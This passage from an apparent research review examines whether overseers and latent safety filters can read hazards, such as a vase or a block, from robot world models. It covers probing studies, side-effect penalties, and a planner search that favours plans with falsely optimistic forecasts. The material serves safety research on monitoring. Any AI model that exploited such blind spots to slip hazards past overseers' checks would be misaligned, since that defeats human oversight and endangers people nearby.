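*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* uses three dots to test which features survive training. The agent moves one dot, another moves at random, and the third stays still during each episode but changes position between episodes. A linear probe then estimates each dot's position from the latent states, including predicted ones. The table gives the probe's typical error as a fraction of the image width. VICReg and SimCLR are two methods for keeping a self-predictive model from collapsing.

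| Model | Dot the agent moves | Randomly moving dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction (VICReg) | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Self-prediction (SimCLR) | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Self-prediction kept the still dot and largely lost the one the agent moved, even though the predictor was given the actions. Inverse dynamics did the opposite, and reconstruction kept both. A vase is like the still dot until the robot hits it, and like the moved dot while it falls. An overseer needs to know about the vase in both states, but neither experiment includes an object that stays still until the agent disturbs it.

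Inverse dynamics is the only approach in Pendharkar's table that keeps the vase's type but discards the television's. With informative actions, it scored 100% on the vase's type and 51% on the television's, and it also kept both relevant types. This combination would make the robot both robust and easy to check.

The recordings behind that row came from an agent that usually took the best action and explored 20% of the time. Since the best action matched the relevant patch, the recorded actions revealed the patch's value. With random actions, the score on the uncontrollable, relevant type fell from 100% to 52%. The controllable types may not need such recordings. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that encoders trained with inverse dynamics on random movements tracked the dots that the actions moved and ignored a dot that moved by itself. Pendharkar's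 controllability-based encoder was less reliable on random actions, averaging 67% across one run that scored 100% and two that stayed near chance.

The main environment may also make inverse dynamics look better suited to the vase than it is. The image contains only the patch and stripes that move regardless of the action, so an encoder has to record a controllable patch to infer what the agent did. In a room, the robot's own movement may be enough to infer the action.

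### How much the experiment can support

The study is a preprint by one author, and most results come from three training runs. The small number of runs matters less for the main contrast, because the scores are either near chance or perfect and barely vary. The controllability-based scores are much less certain. The results are also slightly inconsistent in the second environment, where self-prediction scores 61% in the test of predictability but 52% in the test of latent size, apparently with the same settings.

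Pendharkar repeated the test of uncontrollable, relevant features in a gridworld but reports the full table only for the main environment. The evidence about the vase's type therefore comes from one set of 12 by 12 images. The patch fills a sixteenth of each image, while a vase covering 40 pixels of a 64 by 64 image would fill about a hundredth. Reconstruction's perfect score may be partly due to the patch's large size and the simple background.

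The probes read latent states computed from the current image, not predictions several steps ahead, so a perfect score doesn't show that an overseer could read the outcome of a plan from the model's forecast. Pendharkar also doesn't train agents to act on these latent states, so the experiment measures what the encoders record, not how well a robot would perform with them.

The comparison with bisimulation is weaker still, because it uses a single training run. Pendharkar measures the distance between the average latent states for the two values of an uncontrollable but relevant patch, rescaled by their spread. The distance is 0.105 for self-prediction and 1.998 for both reconstruction and the supervised reference. The paper compares these figures with a theoretical bisimulation distance of 1.0, but the scales differ, so the result shows only that self-prediction barely separates two states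 that are distinct under bisimulation.

The theoretical figure of 1.0 is correct for the metric that takes the maximum over all actions. Pendharkar calls this figure an on-policy distance, but the on-policy distance is zero for a policy that always answers correctly, as with the warning light earlier, and for one that chooses at random.

Pendharkar did not train DBC or any other encoder on a bisimulation loss alone. Toso and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they found that reward prediction had a negligible effect in their navigation task and left it out of their main experiments. The reward-trained encoder is also a poor substitute for DBC. Its loss provides no incentive to encode an irrelevant patch, but DBC's loss would pull the latent states for the two patch values together, so DBC could lose information about a vase that self-prediction with reward would keep.

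## Reading distractors and objects out of trained models

Other researchers have applied probes and post-hoc decoders to models trained on robot tasks, games and video. Unlike Pendharkar, some also read predicted states, which an overseer must do to check a plan.

### Fitting a probe and testing it

To fit a probe, a researcher freezes the world model, records latent states z together with the true value y of some feature, and fits a small model that computes y from z. For a position or an angle, a common linear choice is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

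Σ (y − w·z − b)² + α‖w‖²

The penalty α‖w‖² keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in its training data. The researcher then tests the probe on new recordings and reports

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of y)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. Some papers report the normalised error, 1 − R², where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

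A latent state often has hundreds of numbers, and a probe with that many weights can seem to find a pattern where none exists. To test for this with a shuffled-target control, the researcher randomly reassigns the true values to the latent states and refits the probe. If the shuffled version scores about zero and the real one scores well, the probe's flexibility can't explain the result.

Shuffling destroys indirect links as well as direct ones, so the control can't show whether a probe's prediction of the vase's condition depends on the vase itself or on the robot's route. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) removed indirect links from the data instead. They built three simple video games, including a version of Pong, in which every feature starts at a random value, independent of the others.

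The paper that introduces MotionJEPA also compares linear and nonlinear probes. In one test, an arm had to reach a target, and the researchers tried to read the target's position from five models, including MotionJEPA and LeWorldModel (LeWM). A linear probe had an average error of 0.124 or 0.125 with every model. A small neural network reduced the error to 0.052 for LeWM and 0.046 for MotionJEPA, but left it at 0.125 for a model trained with inverse dynamics. The linear results alone would have suggested that all five models had lost the target's position.

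However, flexible probes need more data. The largest probe in *MotionJEPA* learned from a million short recordings, while an overseer might have only a few hundred labelled pictures of broken vases. The latent state can therefore contain a fact that the overseer has too little data to extract.

Even a large probe can miss information that is only faintly encoded, so its failure is more informative if the same probe succeeds on a comparable network. Karmann and colleagues therefore probed an encoder with random, untrained weights. In Pong, the normalised error for the ball was 0.14 with the untrained encoder and 1.00 after LeWM's training. The network and probe designs were the same in both cases, so training must have removed information about the ball or made it much harder to read.

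In the golf game, a probe for the ball already had an error of 0.99 on the untrained encoder, so LeWM's error of 0.94 is not evidence that training removed information about the ball. The error on MotionJEPA was 0.03, so the probe could read the ball when a different loss led the encoder to represent it.

### Decoders that fill in missing detail

A post-hoc decoder is like a large probe with every pixel as its target, and it always produces a complete picture, whatever the latent state leaves out. If a decoder D learns by minimising squared error, its best output for a latent state is the average of all the training images o that share that state:

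D(z) = E[o | z]

Suppose the latent state omits the vase, and the vase is standing in 90% of the matching training images. The decoder then outputs a mixture of 90% vase and 10% bare floor, which looks like a slightly pale but intact vase even if the real one is broken.

The average has the opposite effect on a small object that could be anywhere, making it almost disappear. If a box is equally likely to be in any of 20 separate places, each place gets only 5% of the box's colour. So an overseer can conclude little from an intact vase in a decoded image until someone has decoded pairs of real images that differ only in the vase and checked that the decoded images differ too.

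### Distractors in six manipulation tasks

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used a linear probe and a decoder to look for distractors. One of their six tasks is to push a T-shaped block into place while a dot and a bar move across the scene. The other five use simulated robot arms, while two grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot handles, wobble in the background. All the distractors move independently of the robot's actions. The models learned from images and actions in about 200 human demonstrations per task.

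The comparison includes four world models of similar size, each trained five times per task. RecWAM, like Dreamer, is reconstruction-based. It predicts the next frame and the next actions together, using image codes from a network trained to reproduce the frames. LeWM has no policy, so the researchers added one to its frozen latent states.

LeWAM, the paper's new model, extends LeWM by learning to predict the demonstrator's next actions, infer the actions between two known frames, and predict an earlier latent state from later ones. The errors in all these predictions train its encoder.

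The table gives the average R² of ridge probes on new episodes, with the distractors first and the task state second. The task state covers the positions of the robot and the object, plus the block's angle or the gripper's opening. Negative scores count as zero. The shuffled-target control scored zero or less for every model and task.

| Task | Dreamer | RecWAM | LeWM | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
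| PushT | 0.03 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| Lift | 0.81 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.26 | 0.00 / 0.42 |
| Can | 0.01 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.84 |
| Square | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.90 |
| ToolHang | 0.23 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.93 |
| Transport | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.88 |
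| Average | 0.19 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.80 |

The probe could not read the distractors from either reconstruction-free model in any task. LeWAM had the highest average score for the task state, and its policy matched a reference policy with the same encoder design but no world model. An agent can therefore perform well among distractors while its latent state contains almost nothing readable about them. The researchers trained and tested every model with distractors, so the results don't show how much better LeWAM would have done without them.

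Reconstruction didn't guarantee readable distractors either. RecWAM kept them in every task, but Dreamer's score ranged from 0.81 on Lift to zero on Transport. These results qualify Pendharkar's table, in which reconstruction preserved every patch perfectly. Transport's low score might be due to putting two camera views into one frame, which leaves fewer pixels for each box, but Dreamer also scored only 0.01 on Can, which uses the same image size as Lift. Hegde and colleagues do not explain the variation.

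A score of 0.00 here means a linear probe recovered no useful information. On Lift and Can, the probe's predictions for LeWAM still correlated weakly with the true distractor positions (0.16 and 0.20), so a little information about them may remain.

The researchers also fitted a post-hoc decoder to LeWAM and decoded five predicted frames. In the PushT example, the distractors were almost entirely missing. The block was in the right place but its angle was blurred, in the predicted frames and in the frames decoded from real images. It is unclear whether the blur comes from the decoder or the latent state, because the published probe score combines the block's angle with several positions.

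In the Lift example, the grey boxes were missing or in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder inventing them. An average over possible positions would have looked like a faint smear, so a real decoder can be more misleading than the simple formula suggests. A misplaced distractor is harmless, but an overseer could not tell an invented vase from a real one by its appearance.

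Dropping distractors was not enough for good control. LeWM dropped them as completely as LeWAM did, but the policy trained on its latent states performed very poorly. Distractors were easy to read from RecWAM's latent states, yet its policy was only slightly worse than the reference. Across these four models, performance follows the average task-state score more closely than the distractor score. Even that relationship is weak, since LeWAM's policy succeeded in 94% of attempts on Lift, where its task-state score was only 0.42.

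### Models that keep the background and lose moving objects

LeWM's scores of zero could suggest that self-prediction leaves out irrelevant information, but it also left out much of the relevant information in the games that Karmann and colleagues built. The table shows the normalised error of their large nonlinear probe, averaged over three training runs. The inverse-dynamics column shows their test of Ivashkov and colleagues' method.

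| Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWM | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| Pong: bats, which the agent moves | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.005 |
| Golf: wooden background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 1.003 | 0.033 |
| Golf: ball, which the agent moves | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Golf: moving bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 0.095 |

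LeWM kept the score in Pong and the piece of wood grain behind the golf course, both of which change slowly or not at all within a recording. It lost the bats, the balls and the moving bars. Inverse dynamics kept only what the agent moved directly. The true state of each game has at most ten numbers and the latent state has 192, so lack of space can't explain why this information was lost.

Different settings help in some games. Raising the weight of LeWM's anti-collapse term from 0.09 to 100 reduced its error to 0.16 for the Pong ball and 0.02 for the bats. But a search over ten weights hardly improved the average result in golf. The paper's opening figure shows LeWM as keeping the bats, which is true of this retuned version but not of the default.

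Developers cannot detect such failures from the training loss alone. In a third game, where a dinosaur has to jump over cacti, LeWM's error for the dinosaur's height fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and then rose to 1.0 by step 20,000, with no sign of the problem in the loss.

The wood grain stays fixed during a recording and varies between recordings, while NVIDIA's dot, bar and boxes keep moving. LeWM's results in both studies therefore roughly fit the theory that self-prediction favours slow features. The dot in PushT fits less well, because LeWM dropped it even though it follows a smooth curve that should be fairly easy to predict.

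Losing moving objects also hurt control. When Karmann and colleagues added wood-grain backgrounds to four planning tasks, LeWM reached the goal in an average of 20% of attempts over a 25-step plan, compared with 82% for MotionJEPA. Images decoded from LeWM often showed the background clearly while the robot or the object was faint or missing. An overseer would notice the problem from such an image, whereas a low score from a single probe would show only that one feature was hard to read.

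MotionJEPA adds a loss based on the difference between consecutive images. One network encodes the difference image oₜ₊₁ − oₜ as a vector dₜ, and another has to predict dₜ from the latent states before and after:

L = ‖zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁‖² + 0.5 · ‖dₜ − d̂ₜ‖² + 0.25 · SIGReg(z) + 2 · SIGReg(d)

The SIGReg term on d keeps the difference vectors varied, so the latent states have to record what moved. The SIGReg term on z still favours steady features. A vase appears in a difference image when it falls but not while it stands, so the two terms together favour recording it in both conditions. They would also favour recording a television, because this loss doesn't depend on the reward or on what the agent can control.

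Models trained on real video show the same bias towards the background. *H-JEPA* tested self-prediction on DROID, a collection of robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. Differences between episodes accounted for 75% of the variance in the latent states, compared with 28% in a simulated task whose scene barely changed. Without an inverse-dynamics term, the encoder kept the scene and discarded the robot arm, and the planned movements were no closer to the expert's than if the arm had stayed still.

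*H-JEPA* also shows that a probe's result can depend on which part of a model it reads. The system stacks several world models, each with its own latent state, and each level predicts in steps twice as long as the level below. In one environment, an agent moves through four rooms while a distractor moves smoothly and occasionally jumps to a random place. A nonlinear probe could read the distractor's position at the lowest level but did so less and less accurately at higher levels, while the agent's position stayed readable at every level. In decoded images, the distractor also gradually faded at higher levels.

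In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position but also lost a controllable feature, the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict over long steps. This matters for checking plans because the higher levels forecast as far as the final goal, while the lowest level normally plans only to the next subgoal. An overseer could see from the higher levels that the robot would pass the vase, but perhaps not that a leg would hit it.

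However, the effect depends on the data. The higher levels dropped little when the fastest features changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, as in the manipulation tasks.

### From encoded images to forecasts

Karmann and colleagues fitted separate probes to states that each model had predicted up to five steps ahead. MotionJEPA's error rose from 0.01 on encoded images to 0.24 on predicted states for the cactus, and from 0.10 to 0.26 for the golf bars. It hardly changed for the sky colour and the wood grain. Even a model that encodes everything in the current image can therefore lose information about moving objects within a few steps.

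An average error can also hide a failure to predict rare events. In the dinosaur game, the player's number of hearts stays the same until the player hits a cactus and loses one, just as the vase stays intact until a collision. LeWM's error for the hearts was only 0.017 in predicted states, although it largely failed to encode the dinosaur and recorded the cactus poorly. Each lost heart changes the recorded value by 0.1, and the starting values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Missing a loss would therefore add only about 0.12 to the normalised error of that prediction. If 5% of the predictions involved a lost heart, missing all of them would raise the average by 0.006. A researcher would have to score those cases separately to find out whether the model predicts collisions.

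A predictor can also lose an object that its encoder has recorded. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied this with V-JEPA 2, a large self-predictive video model from Meta. They rendered pairs of videos that were identical except within a narrow strip, where a moving ball either continued or vanished. They hid the strip from the encoder and had the predictor fill in the strip's latent description. They counted the ball as still present if the prediction was closer to the encoder's description of the video where the ball continued than to its description of the one where the ball vanished.

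One of the three model sizes kept a moving ball in 92% of 60 scenes at the moment it went out of view, but in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The other sizes also lost a moving ball within 0.3 seconds. The models kept a stationary ball more often, but after half a second they still had it in only 13% to 41% of scenes on average, depending on their size. Copying the last visible view would have kept it in 97% to 98%.

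After an opaque box closed over the ball, a linear probe on the encoder's output correctly identified whether the box contained the ball at least 91% of the time for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed. This information was available to the predictor, but the same probe, applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, detected the ball in only 2% of scenes.

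A new probe, fitted to the predictor's output, distinguished these scenes from controls without a ball in the box with 99% to 100% accuracy. The prediction therefore contained some information from the earlier frames, but not in the form the encoder usually uses to represent a ball in that place. An overseer who fits a probe to camera images and applies it to predictions may therefore miss information that a probe fitted to the predictions would find. However, the new probe may be detecting that a ball was visible earlier, not that the model predicts one is there now.

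These results don't show that models trained by self-prediction inevitably lose information about hidden objects. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the remaining scene, as in the model's original training, one model size retained information about the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. Further training on natural video also made the information last longer. Reconstruction didn't prevent the loss either, since VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, retained information about a large ball for at most 0.3 seconds.

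Three thousand extra training steps on artificial scenes with boxes made V-JEPA 2 predict the hidden ball in every test scene. But in the test with the hidden strip, the retrained model kept predicting the ball in 65% to 100% of scenes for up to 1.6 seconds, even when the last frames showed that the ball was gone. An overseer would then get a clear reading that reflects the training scenes more than the current scene.

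A standard test of intuitive physics did not distinguish between these cases. The box training raised one model's score from 84% to 93%, and similar training without the box-specific masks raised it to 94%.

A delivery robot could easily block its own view of the vase as it passes, so forecasts about hidden objects matter for its plans. Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes robot actions as input, and most of their scenes were simple renderings. They identified a failure that a robot's world model might have, but did not show how common it is.

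### High rewards and unfamiliar plans

An agent can also earn high rewards with a poor forecast. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. No two real states may share a latent state, and predicting in latent space must give the same result as letting the real event happen and then encoding it:

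f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here s is the real state, f the real dynamics, r the map from real states to latent states, and f̂ the model's prediction. The standard is stricter than control requires, because a faithful model would have to represent even the television.

Latent rollout consistency measures the second condition. The model starts from a real recording and predicts H steps ahead using the recorded actions. The score is the R² between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real images. A collapsed encoder can also score well, so nonlinear probes are used as a second check.

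One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks without distractors, training each model four times. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, with images as input, ten-step consistency was 30% for TD-MPC2, 64% for DreamerV3 and 97% for LeWM. Reward was a poor guide to forecast quality, since TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could solve the tasks, while LeWM earned only 151 points, compared with 757 when it received the true positions and velocities.

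The agents that learn from reward can succeed despite errors in the predicted states, perhaps because their policies and value estimates compensate. LeWM lacks these, and its forecasts don't stay accurate long enough to cover swinging up the pole. Some of the low scores may also come from the test recordings, which used random actions that a trained policy would seldom take. DreamerV3 reconstructs its images, so having a decoder doesn't ensure that the decoded forecast is accurate.

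Probes on encoded images would not reveal the problem either. In a separate demonstration, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true simulator and added noise only to its predictions. The reward fell, but linear and nonlinear probes still recovered the current state perfectly. Scrambling the state with a reversible nonlinear function made the linear probe do badly even without noise, while the nonlinear probe remained perfect.

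In the trained models, nonlinear probes generally read positions well but speeds less well, with errors of 3% to 22% of the shuffled control's error. A single image doesn't show speed, so the model has to infer it from several frames. For the vase, speed could determine whether the model predicts a gentle touch or a fall.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) had already found a related weakness in MuZero. For *What model does MuZero learn?*, they trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on a moon-landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned. The error was close to zero for short series but grew with length, even for the agent's own usual behaviour. So the trained model was not value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

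The errors were larger for actions that the agent rarely chose. He and colleagues then searched the model without guidance from the agent's policy, using simulated random play to estimate the value of each position. This search failed completely in the moon-landing game and Breakout, and had limited success in the pole-balancing task. In MuZero's normal search, the policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues caution that versions of MuZero with additional training losses may behave differently.

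This is a problem for an overseer who wants to compare the robot's plan with an alternative. If the robot nearly always takes the straight route, which breaks the vase, the forecast for the detour is likely to be less reliable.

A search for the best plan may favor plans whose forecasts are too optimistic. In the NVIDIA study, planners that searched freely over actions succeeded in only 3% to 8% of attempts, whichever world model they used. When they considered only actions that LeWAM's own policy could generate, they succeeded in 79% to 98% of attempts on Lift, Can and Square. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the free search had found actions whose predicted results were false, although they did not measure the forecast errors of the chosen plans directly. If they are right, a decoder would show the overseer the same false success that led the planner to choose the plan.

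## Whether an overseer needs the information that is dropped

A latent state that omits the vase is a problem only if someone has to learn about the vase from it. The argument that overseers are in this position has three premises:

- Overseers have to judge consequences that the reward leaves out.
- They judge those consequences from the predictions of the planner's own world model.
- Training a model to be robust to distractors removes what the reward leaves out.

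If all three are true, overseers will miss some of the harms they are supposed to catch. But designers can include more in the reward, overseers can use their own cameras, and a model may be able to resist distractors without discarding information about the vase.

### Harms that nobody listed

A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, and then even an exact bisimulation encoder has to record the vase. Amodei and colleagues agree that this works for any harm the designer thinks of in advance, but they doubt that anyone could list every kind of damage a robot might do, such as shorting an electrical socket or scraping the walls. An overseer is most useful for catching the harms that the designer didn't list.

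A more ambitious reply is to make the agent avoid side effects in general, so that nobody has to check whether its plans would break a vase. The simplest method penalises the distance between the current state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues warn that such penalties may depend heavily on how the agent represents the state. For example, a spinning fan could count as a constant part of the room or as something that keeps changing.

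Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise lost options instead. At each step, their agent loses reward in proportion to

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Here sₜ is the current state, and s′ₜ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. Without discounting or randomness, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The sum runs over all |S| states.

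Suppose the delivery robot can stand in 10 places and the vase is either standing or broken, which makes 20 states. Before a collision, the robot can reach all 20. Afterwards, it can reach only the 10 with a broken vase, so d is 10/20, or 0.5. If the representation merges the two conditions of the vase, there are only 10 states, the robot can still reach all of them after the collision, and d is 0. The penalty has no term for vases, but it works only if the representation distinguishes a standing vase from a broken one.

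Comparing with doing nothing also requires forecasting events the agent doesn't cause. In one of the paper's test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would be irreversible. Comparing with doing nothing removes this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

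Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want another task done in the same room. For example, a robot that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete possible later tasks, with one task for each possible goal state. The method excludes tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing. But if no goal state includes the vase, no later task depends on it.

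In an example from the same paper, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The earlier stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase would break by default. The later method runs the default policy from the start of the episode, when the door was still closed, so the agent has a reason to close it. To predict this harm, a model has to represent the door, the wind and the vase.

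### A side-effect penalty built from an encoder

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action for changing how well the agent could do on other rewards. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the formula

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each of the n auxiliary rewards has its own Qᵢ, the total discounted amount of that reward the agent could still collect after the action. Suppose a single auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step on which the vase is standing, with a discount factor of 0.99. Knocking the vase over reduces Q from 100 to 0. With λ = 0.001 the penalty is 0.1, which is more than the 0.03 that the robot gains by taking the straight route.

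Turner and colleagues learned their auxiliary reward from images rather than choosing it by hand. Their agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and they trained an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, on the results. It compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. They did not use the task reward to train this encoder. If they had used an exact bisimulation encoder trained on the task reward, the number would have been the same for a standing and a broken vase, and the penalty would not have reflected the collision.

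SafeLife is a game in which the agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells and can easily destroy green cells that don't affect its reward. In this game, AUP caused 28% as much damage to green cells as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on the easiest building task, and 63% as much on one with more green cells. On a third building task, where new cells appear at random, it caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. On a removal task, it still caused three-quarters as much damage.

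These results also suggest that a penalty can work without a detailed record. One number can't describe every green cell, and in most settings encoding the scene with more numbers led to more damage. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers what an agent can achieve under many rewards, so almost any one of them will reflect some of the loss. But replacing the encoder with a random weighted sum of pixels halved the damage on only one task and did little on the others. The agent's policy also learned from the game's full internal state, so the experiment doesn't test an agent whose latent state omits the green cells.

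If the check is automated, the agent therefore needs the information instead of the overseer. A person may no longer have to read the vase's condition from the model, but the penalty still has to depend on something that changes when the vase breaks.

### Checking a plan without the planner's latent state

An overseer with a camera in the room can see that the vase is standing, even if the robot's encoder leaves that out. To forecast what will happen to the vase, the overseer could train a separate world model that reconstructs images, give it the current image and the robot's planned actions, and look at the predicted images. This model never chooses an action, so it doesn't need to be good at control.

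A separate model has an advantage over decoding the planner's own predictions. If the planner chose a plan because a mistaken prediction made it look better than it was, the decoded predictions would repeat the mistake. A separate model would fail to reveal the problem only if it made the same mistake.

It needs suitable training data, though. Keon Woo Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a model can predict recorded events well without learning what would happen under different actions. A model trained on security camera video might learn that vases in the room stay upright, because nobody in the recordings ran into one. The overseer needs recordings that include the robot's actions and, ideally, cases where a vase falls.

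Replanning also makes it harder for the overseer to look far ahead. CausalDreamer, for example, executes 16 actions and then makes a new plan from a new image. To see past those actions, the overseer would have to feed the second model's predicted images into the robot's own encoder and planner, and repeat this at every replanning step. The result would be reliable only if the predicted images were realistic enough for the robot to plan from them as it would from real ones.

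A separate model also doesn't reveal what the planner itself predicts. If the separate model shows the vase falling, the planner may have predicted the fall and given it no weight, or its latent states may contain no vase. In the first case, a developer could add a penalty to the planner's score without retraining the world model. In the second case, a penalty would have nothing to apply to, so the developer has to change the encoder or give the planner another source of information.

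Overseers therefore don't have to rely on the planner's world model, but many robot safety systems do. A latent safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action using a world model's latent states and overrides it if it looks dangerous. In the design from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier ℓ assigns each latent state a safety margin, which is negative if a failure has occurred. The filter then learns from futures simulated by the world model. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, who built such a filter for the pan of wax, its score for an action is

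Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′) }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The score is the worst margin the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Like any check computed from the latent state, this score can't protect a vase that the state omits.

Later designs loosen other restrictions but not this one. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the forbidden condition while the robot is running, which would suit an overseer who thinks of the vase late, but the latent states must still be able to express that condition. The filter in *When World Models Lie* compares the predicted latent state with the one encoded from the current image, and acts more cautiously when they differ. If both omit the vase, the comparison gives no warning about it.

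*JEPA-Shield* (2026) builds on LeWorldModel, whose loss contains no safety labels and whose planner uses one vector for the whole image. JEPA-Shield's safety component instead uses the same encoder's separate outputs for small patches of the image, which may still show where an obstacle is when the single vector doesn't.

### True background and things the reward omits

Robust training need not remove everything the reward leaves out. Robustness to the television requires only that the television not interfere with planning. The vase must also be discarded only if training selects features by reward alone, as an exact bisimulation encoder does. LeWAM learned without a task reward, and its latent states had no readable distractors but gave the best average readings of the robot and the objects it handled. Those objects were part of the task, though, so we can't infer from this result what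 would happen to a vase.

Sorting by controllability would keep the vase and drop the television, but it could also drop things the overseer needs. In the example of the open door, the agent can't control the wind and the wind doesn't affect its reward, so the wind would be dropped along with the television. But a model without the wind can't predict that the vase will fall. An overseer needs the features the robot can damage and anything else that affects whether they are damaged. A person walking through the room may also look like background until the robot's route crosses theirs.

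True background is therefore whatever affects neither the task nor anything people want protected. No training method can identify it from the delivery reward, and a method that uses only the robot's actions can identify it only partly.

### A safety filter that misses a visible block

Mootz and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. Their planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze, and in each episode they put one block in a random open cell. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two camera images that show the block. A safety filter checks each action, which consists of five pushes, and brakes the ball if the action's danger score is too high. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

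The researchers built the filter on three latent states. One came from the planner's world model, trained without safety labels. Another came from the same design with an added loss for predicting those labels. The third came from a separate, smaller encoder that learned from the safety labels alone and left the planner unchanged.

They calibrated all three filters to the same standard, setting each threshold at the eleventh lowest danger score among 598 hazards kept out of training. A new hazard from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of being accepted. They also prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the hazard and accepts the safe action.

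| Latent state used by the filter | Scene pairs separated | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's design, trained with safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's latent state contained almost no information about the block, although the block was in the images. The planner's filter treated both scenes in every pair the same way, rejecting both actions in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. Adding safety labels to the planner's training hardly helped. The separate encoder detected the block in most cases from the same images.

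An overseer who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would not notice the problem. The planner's own latent state gave the best overall rate, 1.8%, but the filter still let through more than one in seven of the hazards caused by the block. Together, these rates imply that the block caused no more than about an eighth of the recorded hazards. Walls caused the rest, and because they never move, the ball's position is enough to predict a collision with them.

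When the filters ran alongside the planner, the missing block mostly resulted in the robot not moving. Without a filter, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the episodes where the block didn't cut off the route. That fell to 39% with the filter that used the planner's latent state and stayed at 72% with the filter that used the separate encoder. The ball hit the block in 11% of all episodes without a filter, 3% with the latent-state filter and 1% with the separate-encoder filter. With 150 episodes, the last two figures differ by only a few collisions.

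The test is good evidence for one step of the argument, that a reconstruction-free planner can drop a hazard its camera shows and that a filter reading the planner's latent state will then miss it. But the maze had no distracting video and the world model learned without a reward, so the experiment doesn't show that training for robustness made the model drop the block. It also didn't test whether a reconstruction-based model would have kept the block.

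The world model's design offers a simpler explanation. The model learns to predict its next latent state and to infer the robot's actions, and it can do both well with little information from the images because it gets the ball's position and velocity directly. The block also stays still within an episode, and inverse dynamics lost the still dot in the three-dot experiment. Both of the planner's latent states come from a single training run in one simulated maze, so a model that has to rely on its camera might do better.

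### Whether leaving things out makes the rest easier to read

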